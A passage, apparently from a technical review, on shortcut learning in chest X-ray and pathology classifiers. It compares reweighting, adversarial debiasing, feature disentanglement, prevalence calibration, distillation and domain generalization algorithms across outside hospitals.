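About 2.4% of all the images have pneumonia. A PA image with pneumonia therefore gets a weight of 2.4/3.9, or 0.62, and an AP image with pneumonia gets 2.4/2.1, or 1.14. Healthy images get weights close to 1. After weighting, the pneumonia rate is 2.4% in both views.

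Matching makes the rates equal by discarding images, as in the resampling formula given earlier. Janizek and colleagues had to delete 77,117 AP radiographs, about 40% of the images without pneumonia.

The third correction adds the view as an extra input to the network's last layer. The network can then use that input to account for the difference in pneumonia rates between views, so detecting the view in the image helps it less during training. At the outside hospital, every image gets the same average value for this input, so the input doesn't affect how the images are ranked. However, the network can still detect the view from the pixels.

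### An adversary that reads the cue from the score

The fourth correction adds a second, much smaller network, called the adversary. It receives only the pneumonia score s and predicts the view from it. If it does better than guessing, the score depends on the view. The diagnostic network is then trained to minimize:

loss = −log p(y | x) + λ × log p(v | s)

The first term is the ordinary cross-entropy for image x. In the second, p(v | s) is the probability that the adversary assigns to the true view, and λ, which Janizek and colleagues set to 1, controls the strength of the correction. When that probability falls from 0.9 to 0.5, the second term falls from −0.11 to −0.69, so the diagnostic network lowers its loss by making the view harder to predict.

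The training runs as follows:

1. Train the diagnostic network in the ordinary way.
2. Freeze it and train the adversary for one pass through the data.
3. With the diagnostic network still frozen, train the adversary for another full pass.
4. Freeze the adversary and update the diagnostic network on a single batch of images, using the loss above.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the adversary can only guess and the pneumonia predictions stop improving.

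The adversary trains on a full pass through the data for every batch used to train the diagnostic network, because the network could easily defeat an adversary that never changed. For instance, it could give AP images the scores that PA images used to get. The adversary would learn this new pattern after another pass through the data, so the diagnostic network can defeat it permanently only by producing scores that carry no information about the view.

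This requirement is slightly too strict. Pneumonia rates differ between the views, so even a perfect detector's scores would help predict the view. In CheXpert the effect is negligible, because an adversary given the true labels would reach an AUC of only 0.509. If the cue were the hospital, with the pneumonia rates at Mount Sinai and the NIH, the adversary would reach 0.665, and the training would penalize a perfect detector. Some later methods avoid this by applying the adversary to sick and healthy patients separately.

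The adversary can also check a model somebody else trained. Janizek and colleagues found that a network could identify both the view and the patient's sex from the image almost perfectly (AUCs of 1.0 and 0.9997). An adversary could predict the view but not the sex from an ordinary detector's pneumonia score. That makes sense, because men and women in CheXpert have almost the same pneumonia rate (2.39% and 2.42%), so knowing the sex doesn't help predict pneumonia.

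They tested the check on four training sets modelled on the engineered cohorts of Zech and colleagues, but used the imaging view as the cue instead of the hospital.

| Pneumonia rate in PA images compared with AP | AUC of the adversary for the view | AUC for pneumonia on MIMIC-CXR |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.50 | 0.651 |
| 2 times | 0.76 | 0.624 |
| 10 times | 0.92 | 0.585 |
| 100 times | 0.94 | 0.575 |

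As the link grew stronger, the score revealed more about the view and the detector did worse in Boston.

### A smaller gap and a worse model

For the main comparison, Janizek and colleagues trained a DenseNet-121 on CheXpert three times with each method and tested it on MIMIC-CXR. The same software labelled both collections, so differences in labelling should matter less here than in most external tests.

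| Training | CheXpert (internal) | MIMIC-CXR (external) | Gap | Change in external AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.791 | 0.703 | 0.088 | |
| Adversary | 0.747 | 0.739 | 0.008 | +0.036 |
| View as an extra input | 0.793 | 0.715 | 0.078 | +0.012 |
| Matching | 0.684 | 0.689 | −0.005 | −0.014 |
| Reweighting | 0.685 | 0.648 | 0.037 | −0.055 |

Matching removed the gap, but the model then did worse on patients in Boston than the uncorrected model. Reweighting more than halved the gap but lowered the external score the most. Giving the model the view as an extra input left nearly all of the gap but raised the external score slightly. Only adversarial training both narrowed the gap and clearly raised the external score, though it lowered the score at the training hospital by 0.044.

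Matching probably did badly because it left fewer images to learn from, but the study has no control trained on an equally small random sample. The reweighting result is harder to explain. The weights ranged only from 0.62 to 1.14, which seems too narrow a range to lower the internal AUC by 0.106. The researchers drew images for each batch with probabilities based on the weights, instead of multiplying each image's loss by its weight, and something in that procedure may have caused the drop. I wouldn't take this result as evidence against reweighting in general.

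The adversary's gain of 0.036 is promising but uncertain. With three runs per method, the 95% interval extends about 0.04 on either side, so it just includes zero. The internal scores are even less certain, because the CheXpert test set had only 100 pneumonia images, 92 of which the researchers had moved there from the training data.

This is an external test, but at only one hospital. MIMIC-CXR did not come with view labels at the time, so Janizek and colleagues couldn't check whether the link between view and pneumonia was different there. When they used the same method to remove age as a cue, the external AUC was 0.695, no better than with ordinary training. They had expected this, because removing a cue can only be expected to help if its link with the disease changes, and they doubted that the link between age and pneumonia would change much between hospitals.

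### Age, sex and race at five outside collections

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), a different team from the one that built KnoBo, ran a much larger test in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*. The cues were the patient's age, sex, race, and sex and race combined. The team trained 3,456 networks on MIMIC-CXR, one for every combination of four labels, these four attributes, six training methods, 12 settings and three random starts.

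The six methods included ordinary training, resampling, and GroupDRO, which focuses training on the group where the model does worst. Two others, DANN (domain-adversarial neural network) and CDANN, use an adversary. In DANN, the adversary takes the network's internal features as input instead of its final score. CDANN is a version of DANN that also takes the disease label into account. The sixth method averages the network's parameters over the course of training.

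Yang and colleagues measured each model's fairness gap, the difference between two patient groups in the share of sick patients the model misses. With ordinary training, the gap for an enlarged heart was 20 percentage points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those aged 80 to 100. On held-out MIMIC-CXR images, GroupDRO and DANN could close this gap with little change in AUC.

The researchers then tested the models on CheXpert, the NIH images, PadChest and two other datasets. Models with a higher AUC in Boston generally had a higher AUC elsewhere, but a small fairness gap in Boston did not guarantee a small one elsewhere. For fluid around the lungs, with patients grouped by age, the correlation between the gaps in Boston and elsewhere was 0.98. For pneumothorax, with patients grouped by sex and race together, it was −0.50, so models that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere.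 The correlation was negative in five of the 16 combinations of label and attribute, and below 0.5 in three more.

A fairness gap can also appear at an outside hospital when there was almost none in the original data. One ordinary network trained on CheXpert misclassified sick women and sick men as healthy at almost the same rate on CheXpert. On MIMIC-CXR, this error rate was 3.9 percentage points higher for women and 0.8 points higher for men than on CheXpert, which left a gap of 3.2 points between them.

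A developer without outside images has to choose among such models using internal data alone. Yang and colleagues compared eight ways of choosing, considering only models whose internal AUC was close to that of the best ordinary one. For each way, they calculated how much larger the chosen model's external fairness gap was than the smallest gap any of the models achieved, averaged over 42 combinations of collection, label and attribute. Choosing the model whose features revealed least about the patient's age, sex or race gave smaller external gaps on average than choosing the model with the smallest internal fairness gap. Among the training methods, DANN had the smallest external gaps on average.

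This seems to conflict with the pathology experiments of Kömen and colleagues, in which newer foundation models were slightly more robust although their features contained more information about the hospital. But those models differed in size and training data. Yang and colleagues compared networks of one design, trained on the same images for the same task, so the amount of information a network's features contain about the cue may be a better guide there to how much the network uses it.

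The published p-values, one as small as 10⁻¹¹⁷, overstate the evidence. They appear to come from comparing 1,000 random resamples of the same 42 results, and drawing more resamples would make them smaller without adding any patients. The researchers also chose the cut-off separately for each dataset, which a hospital usually couldn't do.

A model can have a small fairness gap and still detect disease poorly, because it can close the gap by missing more patients in the group it used to serve better, much as matching closed the gap between Stanford and Boston. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this risk. They also found that networks with smaller fairness gaps for the "no finding" label tended to have larger differences in calibration between groups. Their study strongly supports measuring a correction's effect on fairness again at each new hospital, but it provides weaker evidence that DANN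 makes a model more accurate there.

### Splitting the features into two parts

Feature disentanglement moves information about the cue to a separate part of the network, whereas an adversary removes it. Robinson, Trivedi and colleagues proposed this method for COVID-19 detectors in *Deep learning models for COVID-19 chest x-ray classification* (2021), and Müller and Berens compared several versions in 2026.

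In their design, the network reduces each image to four numbers. The first two, z₁, predict the disease, and the other two, z₂, predict the cue. The training minimizes:

loss = average cross-entropy for disease and cue + λ × D(z₁, z₂)

D measures how strongly the two parts depend on each other. If they are independent and z₂ holds the cue, then z₁ should be free of it. Müller and Berens tried three measures. Distance correlation and mutual information are each zero only if the two parts are independent. They estimated mutual information with an additional network. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares the distributions of z₁ and z₂.

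They tested these methods on fluid around the lungs in CheXpert radiographs, with sex as the cue, and on drusen (deposits under the retina) in eye scans, with an artificial filter as the cue. Disease and cue matched in 95% of the training images. In the radiographs, the odds of disease were therefore 361 times as high for one sex as for the other. The simplest correction was rebalancing, which repeats images from the rare combinations of disease and cue until all combinations are equally common.

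The first three columns of the table give AUCs. The last shows how often a simple classifier could identify the patient's sex from z₁, where guessing would be right 50% of the time. The adversary has no second part, so the classifier used all the features.

| Training | Radiographs, no link | Radiographs, link reversed | Eye scans, link reversed | Sex identified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.79 | 0.46 | 0.74 | 85% |
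| Rebalancing | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 67% |
| Adversary | 0.83 | 0.64 | 0.93 | 69% |
| Distance correlation | 0.79 | 0.49 | 0.88 | 76% |
| Distance correlation and rebalancing | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.98 | 54% |
| Mutual information | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.97 | 52% |
| MMD | 0.74 | 0.49 | 0.82 | 82% |
| MMD and rebalancing | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.93 | 60% |

Müller and Berens recommend combining rebalancing with distance correlation. On the eye scans, the combination was clearly more consistent, with an AUC that hardly varied between training runs. On the radiographs, where the cue was real, the combination scored 0.85 with the link reversed and rebalancing alone scored 0.84, a difference well within the variation between runs. Rebalancing alone reached that score even though the patient's sex could still be predicted correctly from z₁ 67% of the time. Mutual information worked well without rebalancing but took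 52 minutes to train on the radiographs, compared with 2 minutes for rebalancing and 3 for the recommended combination.

MMD did worst, and Müller and Berens suggest that it may be too sensitive to how the features are distributed. A simpler explanation is that their formula is zero whenever z₁ and z₂ have the same distribution, even when they are identical and therefore completely dependent. Minimizing it therefore doesn't force the cue out of z₁.

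All of this evidence comes from tests that reversed the correlation between the cue and the disease, and Müller and Berens did not test the networks at an outside hospital. The benefits also depended on a very strong link between cue and disease. On the eye scans, the corrections brought clear gains only once roughly 90% of the images with the cue also showed the disease. On the radiographs, several methods already helped at 70% to 85%.

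### Correcting the score for each group

Kina and Petersen (2026), in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, leave the trained network as it is and correct its scores afterwards. Their example is the chest drain. A network trained by ordinary means tends to match its scores to the share of patients with pneumothorax in each group, which is high among patients with a drain and low among those without. The correction converts both groups to one common prevalence:

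corrected odds = model's odds × [q/(1 − q)] / [p/(1 − p)]

Here p is the training-data prevalence in the patient's group, and q is the common prevalence. This amounts to removing the prevalence term from the log-odds of disease, which leaves only the evidence in the image.

Suppose 75% of patients with a drain and 25% of those without have pneumothorax, and q is 50%. The correction divides the odds by three for patients with a drain and multiplies them by three for the others. A score of 0.60 for a patient with a drain drops to 0.33, and a score of 0.40 for a patient without one rises to 0.67. In practice, Kina and Petersen fitted a separate calibration curve for each group, using validation images weighted to make the disease equally common in both.

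They tested the method on CheXpert and on SIIM-ACR, another public collection. In the training data, 75% of the patients with pneumothorax had a drain and 75% of those without pneumothorax had none. They calculated one AUC for patients who fit this pattern and another for patients who didn't, meaning those with pneumothorax but no drain and those with a drain but no pneumothorax. On CheXpert, an ordinary DenseNet-121 had an AUC of 0.995 for the first group and 0.226 for the second. After the correction, both were 0.73. On a combined measure of the two AUCs, the corrected network scored 0.73 and the best competing method scored 0.68.

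Each of these AUCs compares patients with a drain to patients without one, so shifting one group's scores relative to the other's can change it a great deal. The AUC among patients without a drain stays the same as long as the calibration curve keeps them in the same order. This group includes the emergency department patients whose collapsed lung nobody has yet treated. The correction can still help them by raising their scores, which puts more of them above a fixed cut-off, but it doesn't make the network better at telling which patients without a drain are sick.

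The test was also very small. Each collection supplied 100 test images divided equally among four groups, so each AUC is based on 25 sick patients and 25 healthy ones. The AUC of 0.73 has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.14 either side, by the Hanley and McNeil formula. The drain labels for CheXpert came from another network, which had an AUC of 0.84 on a test of 60 images. The researchers kept only that network's most confident predictions.

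The correction seems to have gone too far with two foundation models. In one of them, MedSigLIP, a drain now appears to count against the diagnosis. Its AUC rose from 0.568 to 0.874 for patients who don't fit the pattern, but fell from 0.893 to 0.757 for those who do.

The evidence again comes from a reversed-correlation test. To use the method, a hospital must know whether each new patient has a drain. The method also can't directly correct for the hospital itself as a cue, because the training data has no prevalence for a new hospital.

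### Learning from a cleaner teacher

Recording the cue for every training image is often impractical. Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh (2025), in *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation*, need only a small set of images in which the cue doesn't predict the disease. They train one network, the teacher, on this set, then train a second network, the student, on the rest of the data. The student minimizes:

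loss = cross-entropy + sum over layers of KL(student's prediction, teacher's prediction)

KL (Kullback-Leibler) divergence measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. The researchers attach a small classifier to each layer to get a prediction from it. A student that starts to use the cue becomes confident where the teacher is not, and is penalized.

For pneumothorax, Boland and colleagues trained the teacher on a fifth of a 2,914-image sample from CheXpert. They gave the student's images an artificial cue that matched the label perfectly: faint noise, a small square in a fixed place or a square in a random place. They then tested the networks on 1,000 MIMIC-CXR images, half of them with pneumothorax. The table gives the AUCs.

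| Training | Noise | Fixed square | Random square |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, without the added cue | 0.737 | 0.737 | 0.737 |
| Ordinary, with the added cue | 0.461 | 0.548 | 0.688 |
| With a teacher, with the added cue | 0.733 | 0.759 | 0.763 |

The student network did about as well in Boston as one that had never seen the cue. The guidance has to reach the inner layers. When the researchers applied it only to the final output, the AUC on CheXpert images with the fixed square dropped from 0.747 to 0.640.

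The test used a real outside hospital, but the cue was artificial and absent from the Boston images. The teacher's images were free of that cue but could contain others. CheXpert patients with pneumothorax often have chest drains, and a teacher that has learned to use drains as a sign of pneumothorax will teach the student to do the same. A team that tries the method should also test the teacher on its own, because a student that does no better than its teacher has gained nothing from the larger, confounded dataset.

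*Deep Learning Applied to Chest X-Rays* (2020) takes a related approach to shortcuts from demographics, treatment and image processing. The researchers first train the network on a related task that lacks the misleading link, then on the task of interest.

Ben Ahmed and three colleagues avoided cue labels in *Achieving multisite generalization for CNN-based disease diagnosis models by mitigating shortcut learning* (2022). According to Boland and colleagues, Ben Ahmed's team normalized pneumonia radiographs, cropped them to the region of interest and rotated them, and both internal and external tests showed less influence from biases in the training data. Developers using this method still have to know where shortcuts are likely to be.

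## Domain generalization algorithms against ordinary training

A developer who wants to train a model to ignore a cue usually has to name the cue and record it for every image. Domain generalization algorithms need only the site of each training image. They favour patterns that hold at all the training sites, which may also hold at a hospital that supplied no images. In most tests at outside hospitals, though, the general-purpose algorithms have done no better than ordinary training (ERM).

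### What each algorithm minimizes

Let R_e be a model's average loss at site e. ERM minimizes the average loss over all the training images. Domain generalization aims for a low loss at the worst site:

worst-case loss = the largest R_e over all sites, including unseen ones

Developers cannot calculate a model's error at unseen sites because they have no images from those sites. Each algorithm instead minimizes a quantity they can calculate from the training sites, and relies on an assumption about how sites differ.

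| Algorithm | What the training minimizes | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| GroupDRO (group distributionally robust optimization) | The largest R_e among the training sites | A new site is no harder than the worst training site |
| VREx (variance risk extrapolation) | Average R_e + β × variance of R_e | A model with equal losses at the training sites will have a similar loss elsewhere |
| IRM (invariant risk minimization) | Average of R_e + λ × (slope of R_e with respect to the last layer)² | Some features have the same relation to the disease at every site |
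| CORAL (correlation alignment) | Average R_e + λ × differences between sites in the features' means and covariances | The useful features have the same distribution at every site |
| DANN (adversarial alignment) | Average R_e − λ × loss of an adversary that predicts the site from the features | The same as for CORAL |

Suppose model P has a loss of 0.20 at one hospital and 0.40 at another, while model Q has a loss of 0.34 at both. If both hospitals supply the same number of images, ERM favors P because its average loss is lower, at 0.30. GroupDRO favors Q because its worst loss is lower. The variance of P's two losses is 0.01, so VREx also favors Q if β is above 4. Choosing Q makes sense if P's low loss at the first hospital came from a shortcut. But if the patients there were simply easier to diagnose, choosing Q reduces accuracy without removing a shortcut.

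*Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) introduced IRM. A network's last layer weighs the features that earlier layers extract from the image, and IRM looks for features for which the same weights are the best possible at every training site. If a laterality marker predicts pneumonia strongly at one hospital and weakly at another, the best weight for the marker differs between them, so IRM penalizes features that include it. The slope in the table is zero at a site when no small change to the last layer would lower the loss there.

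CORAL and DANN compare the features themselves. A class-conditional version of DANN makes this comparison separately for sick and healthy patients.

### Training in Boston and California, testing in Spain

Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues (2021), in *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings*, compared ERM with seven domain generalization algorithms on chest radiographs. (This is a different team from the one that studied contrast and sharpness in COVID-19 images.) They trained on 249,995 frontal images from MIMIC-CXR and 191,229 from CheXpert, and tested on 99,934 from PadChest. They chose PadChest because it was the only collection from outside the United States and earlier work had found it the hardest to transfer to.

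Every network was a DenseNet-121 pretrained to classify everyday photographs. For each algorithm, the researchers tried ten random settings, kept the best, and repeated the search five times. In one arm, they chose the settings using held-out images from the two training collections, and in the other, they used the NIH images, which they used for nothing else. The table gives the average AUC on PadChest, with the standard deviation over the five searches in brackets.

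| Algorithm | Eight findings, tuned on training sites | Eight findings, tuned on NIH | Pneumonia, tuned on training sites | Pneumonia, tuned on NIH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.862 (0.007) | 0.845 (0.014) | 0.718 (0.053) | 0.697 (0.046) |
| GroupDRO | 0.856 (0.004) | 0.860 (0.009) | 0.725 (0.048) | 0.730 (0.034) |
| IRM | 0.857 (0.019) | 0.846 (0.011) | 0.711 (0.076) | 0.693 (0.029) |
| VREx | 0.846 (0.006) | 0.844 (0.012) | 0.719 (0.029) | 0.712 (0.034) |
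| RVP (VREx with the standard deviation) | 0.847 (0.019) | 0.838 (0.015) | 0.727 (0.026) | 0.725 (0.051) |
| CORAL | 0.855 (0.010) | 0.850 (0.009) | 0.756 (0.007) | 0.735 (0.017) |
| IGA (aligns the sites' gradients) | 0.794 (0.028) | 0.780 (0.015) | 0.639 (0.051) | 0.643 (0.055) |
| MLDG (rehearses transfer between training sites) | 0.803 (0.009) | 0.805 (0.023) | 0.600 (0.035) | 0.578 (0.039) |

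For the eight findings together, ordinary training (ERM) tuned on the training sites had the highest score in either arm. GroupDRO beat ERM by 0.015 when both were tuned on the NIH images, but with five searches each, the 95% interval for that difference is about ±0.018 and so includes zero.

ERM had room to improve, since an ordinary network trained on PadChest itself reached 0.894 for the eight findings and 0.841 for pneumonia. These scores were 0.032 and 0.123 higher than ERM's.

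CORAL recovered about 31% of the shortfall for pneumonia, the most of any algorithm. Its gain of 0.038 has an interval of about ±0.07, mostly because ERM's results varied widely from one search to the next, while CORAL's hardly varied. A developer who can run only one search might value that consistency, although it was seen on only one outside collection and did not bring a higher score on the eight findings.

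Zhang and colleagues also point out that a hospital with its own labelled images could train a model on them instead of using domain generalization. In their data, this worked better in almost every case, although the model may use shortcuts specific to that hospital.

### Resampling by sex

The same researchers then created a known shortcut by discarding images so that pneumonia was much more common in men than in women at the training sites, less so in the NIH images, and equally common in both sexes in PadChest.

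| Collection | Use | Pneumonia in men | Pneumonia in women |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR | Training | 20% | 2% |
| CheXpert | Training | 10% | 3% |
| NIH | Tuning, in one arm | 7% | 4% |
| PadChest | Testing | 5% | 5% |

The odds of pneumonia were about 12 times as high for men as for women in MIMIC-CXR and 3.6 times as high in CheXpert. These data should suit domain generalization algorithms because the link between sex and pneumonia clearly differs between the training sites.

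Ordinary training (ERM) had an AUC of 0.640 for pneumonia on PadChest, compared with 0.718 before resampling, though some of that drop may come from training on fewer images. GroupDRO scored 0.648, CORAL 0.653 and IRM 0.605. With tuning on the NIH images, VREx scored 0.682 and ERM 0.624. This gain of 0.058 is the largest in the experiment, but its 95% interval extends approximately to zero, and it is the best of seven comparisons. The network trained on resampled PadChest images scored 0.840.

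Few of the algorithms clearly narrowed the gap between men and women in the share of sick patients detected, and those that did were much worse at detecting disease overall.

Zhang and colleagues also tried giving the networks the patient's sex as an input. They conclude that this makes models worse at new sites, but the evidence comes mainly from a parallel experiment on intensive-care records, where ERM's AUC fell from 0.766 to 0.652. On the radiographs, ERM's AUC rose from 0.640 to 0.669, while results for the other algorithms improved in some cases and worsened in others. Janizek and colleagues saw a slight gain from such an input, but they held its value constant at the outside hospital.

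### Choosing the settings decides much of the result

The developer has to choose the penalty weight (λ or β) and when to stop training. Choosing them on held-out images from the training sites tends to favour a weak penalty, because the shortcut still works on those images. If the developer uses images from the test site instead, the test is no longer external.

In another experiment, on intensive-care records, changing the tuning data improved on ERM's result far more than changing the algorithm did. Zhang and colleagues trained networks to predict which patients would die in hospital, and added a column that copied the outcome with some entries flipped. They flipped 0%, 10% and 20% of the entries in the three training regions and 90% in the test region, so a network that relied on the column would be badly wrong there. When tuned on the training regions, ERM had an AUC of 0.305 and the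 best algorithm 0.400. When tuned on a separate group of hospitals where the researchers had flipped half the entries, which made the column useless, ERM's AUC rose to 0.678 and IRM's to 0.733.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) had already made this point for everyday images in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*. In their work, a domain is a source or style of image and corresponds to a site. They built DomainBed, a common testbed with nine algorithms and seven datasets of photographs, drawings and digits, and trained 45,900 networks. They compared three ways of choosing the settings: by accuracy on held-out images from the training domains, by accuracy on each training domain when it was left out of training, and by accuracy on the test domain itself. The table gives accuracy in percent. In the coloured digits, the link between colour and label changes from one domain to another.

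| Settings chosen on | ERM, coloured digits | IRM, coloured digits | ERM, all seven datasets | IRM, all seven datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training domains | 52.0 | 51.8 | 67.0 | 66.0 |
| Left-out training domains | 34.2 | 36.3 | 63.8 | 62.9 |
| Test domain | 58.5 | 70.2 | 68.9 | 69.2 |

IRM looks like a clear success on the coloured digits only when the researchers choose its settings using the test domain. However they chose the settings, no algorithm averaged more than one percentage point above ERM across the seven datasets.

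Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's version of ERM also beat the published results of earlier algorithms. They credit a larger network, strong data augmentation (random changes to the training images, such as crops and colour shifts) and careful tuning. The result means that many earlier gains came from comparison with a weak baseline. Other algorithms could still be useful, since they might benefit from the same treatment. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz recommend that anyone who proposes an algorithm also say how to choose its settings.

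Later work has mostly supported the findings of the 2020 comparison. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) cites ERM++, a more carefully tuned version of ordinary training (ERM) that beat all the recent algorithms on the DomainBed benchmark. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) credits the 2020 comparison with turning the field's attention to rigorous evaluation.

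### Tumour patches from five Dutch hospitals

DomainBed had no medical images. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) is a benchmark of real changes between training and test data, and one of its ten datasets, Camelyon17-WILDS, has become a standard test for corrections in pathology. The dataset has 455,954 small patches from 50 lymph node slides, ten from each of five hospitals in the Netherlands. The task is to determine whether the centre of a patch contains tumour. Three hospitals supply the training patches, a fourth supplies patches for choosing the settings, and the fifth, whose slides look the most unusual, supplies the test patches.

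The researchers trained DenseNet-121 networks from scratch, ten times with each algorithm. The table gives accuracy in percent, with the standard deviation over the ten runs in brackets.

| Algorithm | Training hospitals, held-out patches | Fourth hospital | Fifth hospital (test) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 93.2 (5.2) | 84.9 (3.1) | 70.3 (6.4) |
| GroupDRO | 93.7 (5.2) | 85.5 (2.2) | 68.4 (7.3) |
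| IRM | 91.6 (7.7) | 86.2 (1.4) | 64.2 (8.1) |
| CORAL | 95.4 (3.6) | 86.2 (1.4) | 59.5 (7.7) |

All three algorithms scored slightly higher than ERM at the fourth hospital and lower at the fifth. A team with only the fourth hospital's slides would have picked CORAL or IRM, the two that did worst at the fifth. Variation between runs could explain GroupDRO's deficit of 1.9 points, but not CORAL's of 10.8. For CORAL and IRM, the search had already picked the weakest penalty available.

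The fifth hospital's patches aren't especially hard to classify. When Koh and colleagues moved one of its ten slides into the training set, ERM's accuracy on the other nine rose from 71.0% to 82.9%.

This benchmark tests only part of the problem. Koh and colleagues balanced the patches so that half of those from each hospital show tumour, which means recognising the hospital doesn't help a network predict tumour. The drop at the fifth hospital comes from differences in how the slides look, mostly due to staining, not from a learned link between hospital and tumour. An algorithm that did well here could still fail on data like Mount Sinai's and the NIH's.

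The ranking changed when researchers began to use knowledge of staining. *Out-of-Domain Robustness via Targeted Augmentations* (2023) describes randomly varying the stain colours during training so that the network can't rely on them. *Physics-Grounded Adversarial Stain Augmentation with Calibrated Coverage Guarantees* (2026) introduces a version of this idea called CASA and reports that it scored 93.9% at the fifth hospital, compared with 88.4% for a simpler version. DANN, which uses no knowledge of staining, reached 69.8%, about what ERM scored in 2020. These scores are averages over slides, so they aren't strictly comparable with those in the table.

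Ordinary training alone, also called empirical risk minimization (ERM), still loses accuracy at outside hospitals. In a rerun for *Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference* (2026), ERM was about 97% accurate on patches from the training hospitals but 78.7% and 67.3% at the two held-out hospitals.

### When prevalence differs, matching the sites removes the disease

Like an adversary that reads the score, CORAL and DANN penalize even a perfect detector when one hospital has more sick patients than another.

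If a pneumonia detector's features have exactly the same distribution at Mount Sinai and at the NIH, any yes-or-no rule based on them flags the same share of patients, s, at both hospitals. At Mount Sinai, 34.2% of images carry a pneumonia label, so the rule's error rate is at least the difference between 34.2% and s. At the NIH, where 1.2% do, it is at least the difference between s and 1.2%. The two error rates therefore add up to at least 33.0 percentage points, an average of at least 16.5% per hospital. Calling every patient healthy would give an average error rate of 17.7%, so a detector with perfectly matched features can improve on that by at most 1.2 percentage points.

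In practice, training balances the penalty against the ordinary loss, so the features never match exactly. Prevalence was also much closer between Zhang and colleagues' training sites, at 7.4% and 2.5%, which may be why CORAL still did well there.

The class-conditional version of DANN avoids this problem, but it assumes that the label "sick" means the same thing at every hospital. If one hospital's pneumonia patients are more severely ill, or its radiologists apply the label more freely, as at Mount Sinai, the penalty removes real information about severity.

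IRM has a similar difficulty. It requires a given set of features to imply the same probability of disease at every site. But in the first section's example, the same suspicious image implied a 72% probability of pneumonia at Mount Sinai and 6% at the NIH. A genuine but imperfect sign of disease therefore violates this requirement.

GroupDRO and VREx are flawed here because they rely on each hospital's loss, which depends partly on prevalence. A model that predicted only the hospital's prevalence for every patient would have a cross-entropy of 0.64 at Mount Sinai and 0.07 at the NIH, because outcomes at the NIH are easier to guess. GroupDRO would concentrate on Mount Sinai, and VREx could reduce its penalty by doing worse at the NIH.

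A team can avoid much of this by first resampling or weighting the training images so that every site has the same prevalence. But balancing also makes a model trained with ERM less likely to rely on the site, so the team should train ERM on the balanced data too. Otherwise, the team may credit the algorithm with a gain that came from the balancing.

### Two or three hospitals can't show what is stable

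Even with equal prevalence, a developer can't tell from a few sites which patterns will hold elsewhere. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) shows this for a simple model with equal prevalence at every site and unlimited images from each. In each image, some features relate to the disease in the same way everywhere, while others, called environmental features, relate to it differently at different sites.

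If the network can use only weighted sums of the features, invariant risk minimization (IRM) finds the right predictor when there are more training sites than environmental features. With fewer sites, it relies on environmental features.

An algorithm trained on too few hospitals can mistake a combination of unstable cues for a stable sign of disease. Suppose that at the first hospital, the marker counts 2 points towards pneumonia and the image's contrast counts 1. At the second hospital, the marker counts 1 and the contrast 2. An algorithm that examined each cue separately would reject both, but their sum is 3 at both hospitals, so it looks stable. At a third hospital, the marker counts −2 and the contrast 0, so the sum is −2 and counts against pneumonia. Adding that hospital to the training data would show that the sum is unstable too. With a hundred such cues, though, the developer would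 need more than a hundred hospitals.

Rosenfeld and colleagues prove a worse result for networks that can combine features in any way. There is always a predictor that nearly satisfies IRM's objective and almost exactly matches the ideal predictor on the training sites, but behaves like ERM at a site that is different enough. If the cues are reversed there, it gets nearly every case wrong. The proof doesn't show that training will find this predictor.

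The original IRM paper reports that its theory needs many sites, but that two were often enough in its experiments. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) gives another counterexample, in which several predictors are stable across all sites. For almost any choice of two or more training sites, IRM picks one that does badly at unseen sites.

On this theory, the largely negative results of Zhang and colleagues are unsurprising, because they had two training collections and a chest radiograph has far more than two site cues.

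### Newer arguments against relying on stable features alone

Diaz, Golland and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why Invariance is Not Enough for Biomedical Domain Generalization and How to Fix It* that even if a developer found features that were stable at every site, using only those features would limit performance, because the rest of the image also contains information about the answer. They prove that at any given site, the best predictor that uses both stable and unstable information beats the best one that uses only stable information.

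However, the proof allows a different best predictor at each site. A hospital that installs one fixed model can't choose a predictor for its own site, and unstable information can still cause wrong predictions there.

MaskGen gives a network the raw scan together with features that hardly change between scanners, which come from a second network. During training, it randomly blanks out some of these inputs so that the network can't depend on the raw scan alone. The network outlines organs or tumours and is scored by the Dice coefficient, a measure of overlap from 0 to 100. For prostate MRI at unseen sites, MaskGen scored 84.7 and ordinary training (ERM) scored 83.0. With only five labelled patients for training, the scores were 64.2 and 27.8.

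For this change of site, the gain was large when labels were scarce. With all the labels available, it was small, but MaskGen gained more when the kind of scan changed. When both methods were trained on abdominal CT and tested on abdominal MRI, MaskGen scored 67.5 and ERM 57.4. ERM performed well on the prostate scans partly because Diaz and colleagues gave every method the same extensive augmentation. Outlining a prostate offers fewer chances for a prevalence shortcut than diagnosing a disease, so these results are only indirect evidence about classifiers.

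*Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* recommends using information about the site to make predictions rather than removing it. This makes sense when the relation between image and disease differs between hospitals, as it does when prevalence differs. A new hospital would have to supply suitable information about itself, and the model would need some way to use it for a site that wasn't in its training data.

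### Where the algorithms help

The strongest case for these algorithms comes from data in which every group appears during training but one of them is small. WILDS includes a task of detecting abuse in online comments, and ordinary training does badly on comments that mention certain demographic groups. GroupDRO raised accuracy in the worst group from 56.0% to 70.0%. The medical equivalent would be a detector that misses untreated collapsed lungs because most of its training patients had chest drains. If the developer has recorded which patients had drains, GroupDRO can give more weight to those without one, but this addresses a known group rather than an unseen hospital.

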